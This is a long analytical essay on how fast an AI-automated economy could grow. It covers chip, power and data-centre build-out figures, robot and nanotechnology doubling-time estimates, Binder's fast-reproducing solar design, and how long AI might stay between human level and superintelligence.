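In a reply to readers, Binder (djbinder on LessWrong) doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, because they make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. If chips took a long time to make, he argued, factories could start more of them earlier. He acknowledged that he had not examined chips in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in the tables. He also said that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumed could slow growth substantially, though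 he expected this to be brief. The small share is reassuring if spending more can expand chip production, but much less so if building more of ASML's machines takes years at any price, because every robot and automated office needs chips.

### Tasks that people keep, and rules that keep them

Binder's calculation requires full automation only in the industries that build and supply one another. Binder points out that babysitters and singers could all be human without slowing steel production. If people still had to do one in 20 of the tasks in production, he argues, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone displaced from the other 19 could move to that one. This is the ceiling from the previous section with an elasticity of zero, the strictest case. Reaching it would still require people to learn the remaining work and move to where it is, and they may not be able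 to do so fast enough if output is doubling every year.

Regulation could keep humans in jobs that machines are able to do. Binder expects rules to slow automation but thinks a permanent worldwide ban would be very hard to maintain. A country that allowed robots would become much richer within a few years, and others would be tempted to follow. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him in July 2026, summarises his view as being that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

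This is plausible for rules that mainly add time, since growth remains fast in his calculations even with long construction delays. Prohibitions are different, because a fully automated economy can't reproduce itself if nobody may run a factory without human staff. Binder's argument that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is also weakest at the beginning, when a new entrant would have to import advanced chips and the machines that make them from a few suppliers. Governments that controlled those suppliers could delay everyone else, but they would have to keep cooperating even as the potential gains grew.

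### How likely is it?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, liked Binder's work but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion was possible, and "very little about its likelihood". Binder's calculation assumes full automation, as do the growth models described earlier. Binder largely accepts this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't occur, and that they may be right.

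The history of the self-reproduction rate supports Grilo's caution, because a high rate has never been enough to cause explosive growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the American rate, calculated as if labour were free, was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. If machines had supplied the labour, the economy of 1947 could have doubled in well under a year. It grew at ordinary rates because workers were scarce and people consumed most of what they made.

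Binder's data suggest that existing industry is physically capable of the rapid growth in more abstract models such as Trammell and Korinek's. This makes some forecasts harder to defend, such as full automation with only 4% growth. Someone who expects that outcome needs to explain what would hold the economy back, because mineral shortages and year-long construction projects are not enough.

Full automation could produce growth well below 30% a year, even without any ban, if robots and computing stayed expensive and other conditions were also unfavourable. If machine labour cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy ran on solar power with batteries, and delays and consumption matched his main estimate, growth would be very roughly 10% a year. Output would double in about seven years, which is far faster than today but outside the intermediate range. This estimate multiplies the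 separate effects of expensive labour and solar power, although they could overlap, and assumes that technology does not improve.

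## How fast chips, power plants and data centres are being built

The world's AI computing capacity has been more than doubling every year, which is faster than Binder's fully automated economy would grow, even though people still do most of the work of building that capacity. The industry can grow this fast because it is small and draws memory chips, electricity and electricians from the rest of the economy. It has already begun to run short of some of them.

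### Chips and spending

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a processor that Nvidia launched in 2022. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million. Those chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That average includes the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the capacity that chipmakers added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this rate had been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Recent chips make up most of total capacity, so its growth has slowed too. The total tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data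 Insights* put its growth over a year at 2.6-fold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second quarter, but their combined computing power doubled. The market research firm TrendForce expected AI server shipments to rise by 31% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Server counts understate the growth because each new server has more computing power and uses more electricity.

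Spending has grown faster than the number of machines. In October TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies would make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, up 106% on 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Some of the increase is inflation, as more expensive components are raising the price of each rack of servers (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

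### Buildings and electricity

Companies can take the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The difference implies that each watt does about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier.

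National electricity systems grow far more slowly. The International Energy Agency gives figures for data centres in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and for whole countries in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity, average since 2022 | 230% | 7 months | Epoch AI |
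| New AI computing capacity, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months | Epoch AI |
| Investment by nine cloud companies, 2026 forecast | 106% | 12 months | Telecompaper |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 21 months | IEA |
| AI servers shipped, 2026 forecast | 31% | 2.6 years | Evertiq |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years | IEA |
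| China's electricity use, 2025 | 5.2% | 14 years | IEA |
| US electricity use, 2026 forecast | About 2% | 35 years | IEA |

Forecasters disagree about how long the fast rates can last. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a projection that AI will need 100 GW worldwide in 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate. Running continuously, that much capacity would use about 880 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It has kept this figure close to its 2025 projection despite the investment boom because it thinks shortages have made faster growth less likely.

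### What tenfold growth consists of

Forecasts of AI progress often use a broader measure called effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues multiply three factors: the improvement in computing per dollar, which has continued for about six decades; the growth in hardware spending over the last decade; and the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Each year, developers need about a third as much computing to reach a given level of performance, so the efficiency factor is about three. Genewein and colleagues round the product down to ten and warn that each factor is uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of six instead of three, which would raise the product to more than 22.

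Only the first two factors are physical, and together they multiply hardware capacity by 3.75 a year. The second is the only one that requires the industry to keep growing. Better chips need new manufacturing equipment, but they can deliver more computing for the same budget, and a better algorithm can run on existing chips.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Spending that grew 2.5-fold a year would multiply by about 9,500 over the same period, from $957 billion in 2026 to more than 70 times the world's present output. If spending stayed flat but chips and software kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would still multiply by about 3.4 million, so most of the decade's growth could happen without a vast expansion of industry. That growth could leave physical output almost unchanged,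 because better algorithms would not build houses or railways.

### Why a small industry can outgrow the economy only for a time

Suppose an industry makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the whole economy grows by 3%. After *t* years its share of output is

1% × (2 / 1.03)^*t*

The share is 28% after five years and 54% after six. A seventh year would take it to 104%, which is impossible, so from about then on the industry can grow only as fast as the economy does. Already in the sixth year, the rest of the economy would have to shrink by about a third to free the necessary workers and materials.

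The industry could avoid that squeeze if it added to total output instead of taking resources from other businesses. Once it reached 20% of the economy, another doubling would add 20 percentage points to growth, enough to reach the intermediate range. But producing the extra output would require more workers, or machines that could do their work, so the rapid growth of AI infrastructure today is not evidence that the whole economy could grow at the same rate.

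In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) compare capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with American GDP. This spending rose from 0.6% of GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, well above the telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5% in the late 1990s. If the share kept doubling every year, it would reach 19% in 2029 and 77% in 2031. Wachter and Wachter expect the doubling to stop in 2027, when they estimate the share will be 3.4%.

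These shares overstate AI's part in the American economy, because the companies also build abroad and spend on things like warehouses. Epoch AI counts only investment in data centres and their equipment within the United States, and gets 1.4% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Much of the equipment is imported. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, finds that imports offset much of the investment's contribution to GDP growth in some quarters.

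Wachter and Wachter also estimate what companies must believe about AI to invest so much. In their model, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy. The upper growth estimate would mean roughly 12 extra percentage points a year. The method assumes that companies invest rationally, so if there is a bubble, the results reflect only what companies hope will happen.

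Computing capacity could still grow even if spending on chips no longer grew faster than the economy. With hardware improving 1.5-fold a year and the economy growing by 3%, the capacity added each year would double about every 19 months instead of every nine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the things that may come to limit computing.

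### Memory, turbines and grid connections

An industry can reach this kind of limit much sooner for a single component. The clearest case is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Soto and colleagues use Korean export prices to track the cost of memory. They think how quickly AI becomes cheap enough to compete with human labour will depend partly on whether chipmakers can expand supply enough to relieve the pressure on prices.

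Power equipment takes longer to get. *The IEA Weighs in* lists waits of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers have been cautious about building new factories. Some developers plan to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity from gas. According to the IEA, a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. These developers also face the same wait for turbines.

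New American power plants also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The median wait was five years in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a trade association. The wait may have started to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Many projects in these queues will never be built, and projects totalling 733 GW withdrew in 2025.

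Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more flexible rules and better use of grid technology could let up to 1,600 GW of them connect as grids expand. Much of the delay therefore comes from how grid operators ration access to their lines. Gillett similarly thinks the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it where they need it.

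### Money and consent

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their own earnings. In 2026 their capital spending will take nearly all the cash their operations bring in, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Saxena also reports one research firm's projection of a $600 billion funding gap. Further growth at the recent pace depends on money from lenders and shareholders.

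Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence is that Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt through other companies, for a plan it had announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic would lease. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this, and most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion receive 8.5% because they have no such protection and are repaid after the other lenders.

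The arrangement shows that lenders will fund AI at a price, but it also concentrates risk on Broadcom. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to cover its customer's debts.

The IEA is more cautious and expects the pace of construction to depend on market sentiment, the returns investors expect from AI and the wider economy. A fall in AI shares could therefore delay new projects, although companies with signed contracts would probably finish projects they had already started.

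Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. It now threatens even projects backed by the largest technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). The IEA finds that communities worry about electricity prices and the environment, but adds that data centres need not raise prices where the grid has spare supply, because existing power stations can spread their costs over more sales. Developers can't easily escape opposition by moving to sparsely populated areas. Of 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026).

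### Earlier build-outs

American arms production in the Second World War is the best-known case of an industry growing at this speed. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. Over the same period, war spending rose from about 2% of national output to around 40%. Growth in aircraft production slowed to about 12% in 1944, and the whole pattern, including this slowdown, is close to the calculation for a small industry.

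The whole American economy grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, just short of the intermediate range, though wartime price controls make those figures less exact. The economy also started with a lot of slack, with about 15% of the workforce unemployed in 1940. By 1944 unemployment was close to 1%, and growth slowed once there were few people left to hire.

China's power system is a better guide to the growth a country can sustain over a longer period. Its electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, growing by an average of 12% a year. Its solar capacity started from a smaller base and grew much faster, from about 250 GW at the end of 2020 to nearly 890 GW four years later. That is 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. AI computing is growing faster than either, but partly because chips are improving much faster than power stations.

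In both countries the state removed obstacles that now slow down American data centres. The US government paid for many of the wartime factories, rationed materials and stopped the production of civilian cars in 1942. China's state-owned banks and power companies could finance and approve projects with little effective local resistance. Neither government could create more workers, and the United States ran short of them.

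### What automated labour would change

Automated labour would end the shortage of workers, which wartime America could not do, but it would leave several other problems that wartime America did overcome. Martucci reports that shortages of skilled workers also threaten the largest data-centre projects. Robots that could do electrical work and run building sites would remove that limit. They could also staff new factories for transformers, turbines and memory.

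But manufacturers must first decide to build those factories. A turbine maker may hold back mainly because it fears the boom will end before a new plant pays for itself, rather than because it lacks workers. Cheaper construction would reduce its potential losses, but long-term orders from customers might reduce them more. Chip factories would also still need time to test real wafers.

Finance could speed up construction or slow it down. If machines could replace workers throughout the economy, each new factory would earn much more and investors would compete to fund it. Until then, lenders have to fund the expansion before they can see the returns, and a fall in share prices could interrupt it. Automation is therefore most likely to make funding easier to get after it has succeeded.

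AI could prepare applications and study how new connections would affect the grid far faster than engineers do now, but it could not consent on a town's behalf. Using robots for construction might make that consent harder to get, because it would eliminate jobs that are among the main benefits a data centre offers its neighbours.

Long waits alone would not rule out rapid growth. In the simple machinery economy of the previous section, a five-year delay before new machinery started work would cut the continuous growth rate from 0.6 to 0.21 a year, still just inside the intermediate range. Real queues should slow growth less than that, since a developer can apply years before buying any equipment. Refusals are more serious, but their effect depends on whether projects can move elsewhere. About 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China,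 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Local opposition in the United States could therefore slow the present boom considerably. A longer boom would give other countries time to build the sites that American towns had turned down.

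## How much further new technology could raise the pace

Most of the growth rates so far assume technology close to today's. Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling depends on that assumption, which Binder does not expect to hold for long. Within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and their inventions would change production again. How long an automated economy stayed in the intermediate range would therefore depend partly on those inventions.

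### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages. People first do physical work under AI direction, then robots replace them, and finally molecular-scale machines do the building. They expect it to start later than an intelligence explosion and move more slowly. After training a powerful AI, a company can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. They also think robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, whereas AI algorithms take a year or less.

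AI direction would need little new hardware. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did and advise each of them in real time. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains and round the result down to ten:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Davidson and Hadshar get a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, because studies suggest the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor of three comes from running every firm as well as the top firms. The other factor of two comes from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests all this could happen within a few years, though Davidson and Hadshar accept that the speed would depend on regulation and how well people adapted.

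The gains probably overlap, since the top firms owe part of their lead to better workers. Poorer countries, where most people already do manual work, have too few office workers to double the manual workforce. The extra workers would also need machines. In the standard growth formula, where labour has an exponent of about 0.7, four times as much effective labour raises output only 2.6-fold if capital stays the same. That would reduce the total gain from 12-fold to about eightfold. Even an eightfold gain over ten years would mean growth of 23% a year, so AI-directed labour could put an economy in the intermediate range before robots did most of the work. But the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

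Robots could then remove that limit. It would be enough for a network of factories to make all the machines in the network, even if no single robot could copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double about once a year at the start of this stage.

Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology, their third stage, to be faster still because small things take less time to build. Bacteria reproduce more quickly than large animals, and small objects can take in material faster because they have more surface for their weight. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing and discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. Being small would help less if factories packed billions of tiny machines together, since they would block one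 another's supplies and trap heat.

### How quickly robot factories could improve

If robot technology did not improve, the number of robots would keep doubling once a year. If robots became twice as easy to make, their number would double twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how a product's cost falls as manufacturers make more of it, to estimate how soon this might happen. Costs have halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries and after 2 to 10 doublings in energy industries. For the economy as a whole, halving costs takes about three doublings. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

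If the first doubling took a year, robots would be doubling every week within two to eight years:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost of a robot | Growth in robot numbers before they double weekly | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 7.6 years |

Robots have room for this much growth because there are so few of them. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, which is a billion times as many. In their median calculation, the doubling time falls to a few hours by the time there are that many robots. In their fastest, it falls below one second, which suggests that extending the curves that far is a mistake.

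Industry as a whole has much less room to grow. People already use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so industry could grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it used 5%. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to six or seven weeks, but if costs halved every five, it would fall only to about three and a half months. More efficient use of energy would allow further growth, but robots cannot double every few hours for long if their factories and power stations take weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge uncertainty about these other kinds of capital.

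### What fruit flies can prove

Davidson and Hadshar also draw on biology, where a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Bacteria are faster, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could rebuild a modern economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that plants in the duckweed family can double in under 48 hours and one species of bacteria in less than ten minutes. Predators, disease and hunger normally stop such growth in nature, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect equivalent problems in an automated economy.

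Fruit flies show that physics allows something with muscles, senses and a brain to copy itself within days, but not that a system able to make steel and computer chips could do the same. A laboratory fly also eats food that people have grown and prepared, so its doubling time excludes the time needed to expand the farmland. A self-reproducing economy would have to double its farmland, or other energy source, along with everything else. Duckweed collects its own energy but produces only more duckweed, so it also leaves open whether an industrial system could double that fast.

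Biology doesn't show how fast the best possible machines could be, either. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that living things set only a lower bound on what machines could do, since organisms are far from the theoretical limits of energy efficiency. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, an online discussion, quotes Jacob Cannell's opposing view that evolution gets within a factor of ten of the best possible design. His examples include cells that process information with close to the minimum energy that physics allows. Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, machines might still be able to reproduce much faster than organisms, because evolution favours whatever survives, and slow reproduction is often good enough.

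Engineered organisms might also arrive before artificial nanotechnology. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* imagined creatures that multiplied as fast as fruit flies, then merged and changed form, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, into animals large enough to build mines and factories. They would need no worldwide supply chain, and each step already occurs separately in nature. But nobody knows how to design such a creature, and another reader thought only a superintelligence could search through so many possible designs. If so, engineered biology would not quickly take the world beyond the intermediate range while AI was still near human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a more modest route, in which biologists learn to engineer the molecular machinery of cells and gradually adapt it to build things no living cell makes.

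### Solar power that doubles in weeks

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder instead designs a power system from its materials upwards and calculates how fast it could reproduce itself. He starts with the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on those panels could not grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limited its growth.

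Solar panels now take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designs his to last one year. Each panel is a plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Iron-air batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into metal and letting it rust again. They lose nearly half the energy, but iron ore costs almost nothing.

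With these batteries and 1,000 km of transmission lines, the system pays back its energy in about ten days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy can't spread that cost over decades, because most of its factories are new. Binder allows for this with an equation equivalent to

*g* × (*T* + *gC*) = 1

Here *g* is the growth rate per day and *T* is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. *C* measures how much energy the factories take to build compared with the energy that passes through them. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, has to run for about 16 days before the energy in its products matches the energy in the cell. Adding up all the processes gives a *C* of 154, so *g* is 0.054 and the power system doubles in 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. In all four versions Binder considers, it stays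 between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds 12 days of transport.

Little of this depends on exotic science. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and Binder does not assume that they improve. Most of the gain comes from using less material and accepting a short lifespan. But his design needs perovskite panels, which nobody has yet made at scale, and a battery catalyst that lasts a year, though so far it has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder used AI to help develop the design and size the factories, and cautions against taking the precise numbers too seriously.

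Even if the power system could double in 16 days, the economy as a whole might grow much more slowly. Binder finds that if energy were completely free but everything else used existing methods, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting its doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up too, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains. His calculation is strongest against the claim that energy alone would stop an economy from doubling in weeks.

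Nanotechnology might not be much faster. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, so Binder expects their energy supply to take weeks to double as well. If they could do all their work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

Growth this fast could not last long on Earth. Supplying 100 terawatts, five to six times today's world power use, would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. Covering all the land on Earth with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times today's use. An economy that doubled every 16 days would reach that limit in less than five months.

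This gives a rough idea of where the intermediate range ends. An economy that doubled every few months could stay in the range for several years, but one that doubled every few weeks would reach the planet's limits within a year, even if it still consisted of smelters, batteries and power lines.

### A century of progress in a decade

Binder's design allows for decades of engineering advances. The number of calendar years they would take depends on how much AI speeds up invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI systems collectively match human researchers, they will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how strange this would be, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb test follows the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days, people walk on the Moon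 in 1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the research formula from the growth models described earlier, with exponents of 0.75 for research effort and 2.4 for the level of technology. For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise 21.5-fold (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10), then grow by 40% a year because each advance makes the next one harder. Over ten years, the total increase is about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the formula, that increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

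Research also takes laboratories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by weighting thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%. They estimate that if physical inputs did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

But this adjustment assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking with today's laboratories would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and make technological progress about 2.5 times as fast. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years. The world's laboratories would have to grow nearly 200-fold over a decade to fit that progress into ten years. That growth would be possible in an economy that doubled every year, so rapid industrial growth might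 have to come before, or at least alongside, a century of invention. Davidson and Hadshar similarly expect that some technologies won't be developed until an industrial explosion provides the equipment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make much better use of experiments. It could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the rest. This would probably allow a larger speed-up than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, but some experiments have to happen one after another. They also test a more pessimistic formula, in which progress depends only on the logarithm of research effort. With that formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress a little more than tenfold, and they accept that the case is no longer clear once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

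Fields would speed up by very different amounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. They expect less in high-energy particle physics, which requires expensive experiments, and in drug development, where trials must wait for human bodies to respond. They argue that the slowest fields need not prevent a century of progress overall, because the fastest could raise the average enough to compensate.

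An average is less helpful for predicting when a particular technology will arrive, because mathematics can't replace physical tests such as drug trials. Even Binder's plastic panels would need outdoor tests to show that they last a year, although engineers can shorten such tests by using extra heat and light. An economy might therefore make a century's worth of progress on average and still lack the inventions that would take it out of the intermediate range.

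### How hard particular technologies are

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI will become but much less about how hard particular technologies will be to build. The usual argument for a rapid transformation has two steps. First, once AI automates AI research, AI systems quickly become far better than human experts. Second, enough of these systems invent nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the first step quite plausible, but objects that the second assumes a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. Some technologies are harder to develop than others no matter who does the work, as a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe.

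Epoch AI therefore proposes a three-step method:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. One example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. A researcher might assume, for instance, that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100 chip.
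3. Estimate how long these AI systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

According to Epoch AI, most existing studies measure quantities such as GDP rather than which technologies AI could build. We could know that AI had raised world output a hundredfold without knowing whether anyone had reached the stars or could upload a brain. Epoch AI accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double quickly, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which looks for a plausible way to build a future technology using known physics. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could be ready within decades to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. They did not ask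 how much AI would shorten the work.

Binder's solar system is the only public example Epoch AI could find that includes AI. Binder estimates how fast the system could spread once it worked, but not how long AI would take to invent the missing parts.

Critics might also object that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Epoch AI replies with two successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed how rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first got there. His equation was

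*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

where *v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 7.9 km a second, even ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up. With an exhaust speed of 4 km a second, which liquid fuels can provide, a rocket has to weigh about seven times as much at launch as it does empty. At 1 km a second, roughly what gunpowder can manage, it would have to weigh about 2,700 times as much. Arthur C. Clarke later proposed using three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before it was practical.

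Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that the record might look much worse if every failure were included. It also says that showing a technology is possible with enough resources is easier than predicting when it will exist. But the third step of its method is to estimate how long development would take, and this defence doesn't fully apply there. Tsiolkovsky's equation could show that a liquid-fuelled rocket would work, but not that development would take four decades. A study of nanotechnology might likewise be right about the physics and badly wrong about the date. Its estimates of the resources required, such as the number of experiments and the equipment for them, would probably be more reliable.

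The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests studying a weaker AI to get a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, without having to predict how it would think. Suppose researchers could show that a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would be able to build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. Then a billion much more capable systems could do so too, given the same equipment.

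A negative result would be less decisive, because a superintelligence might still find a quicker way even if expert-level systems needed 50 years. But anyone who expected this would have to say which obstacles greater intelligence could remove. A positive result would matter more for the intermediate range, since it would mean that an economy could leave the range within a few years even if AI never progressed beyond expert level.

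## How long AI might remain between human level and superintelligence

An economy could pass through the intermediate range without superintelligence, and it could still be in the range after superintelligence had arrived. How long AI itself stays between human level and superintelligence is therefore a separate question. The usual argument for a short stay has four premises:

1. The range of human ability is narrow, so AI that reaches the middle is already close to the top.
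2. AI crossed that range quickly in games such as chess and Go.
3. AI will soon be able to do AI research.
4. AI research will then accelerate, because each system will help to build a better one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the fourth premise to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines". If all four premises hold, AI might remain between human level and superintelligence for only months.

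### How wide the human range is

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that in many fields AI went from below a child's ability to expert level within a few years. The distance from expert to genius is smaller, so he expects AI to cover it faster. He adds that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and beat the world's top-ranked player 19 months later, in May 2017. Chess took longer. A program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and another beat the world champion nine years later, in 1997. Chess programs took 30 years to cross the human range, counting from 1967, when one first beat an amateur in a tournament.

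Games are also unusually easy to learn without human examples. AlphaZero, a later program, played against itself, used search to find better moves than its first guesses, and trained on the results. This worked because the rules of a game settle who has won. In most professions, few people can provide examples of the best human work, and nobody can provide examples of superhuman work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it may take years to find out whether a company's strategy was good. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve.

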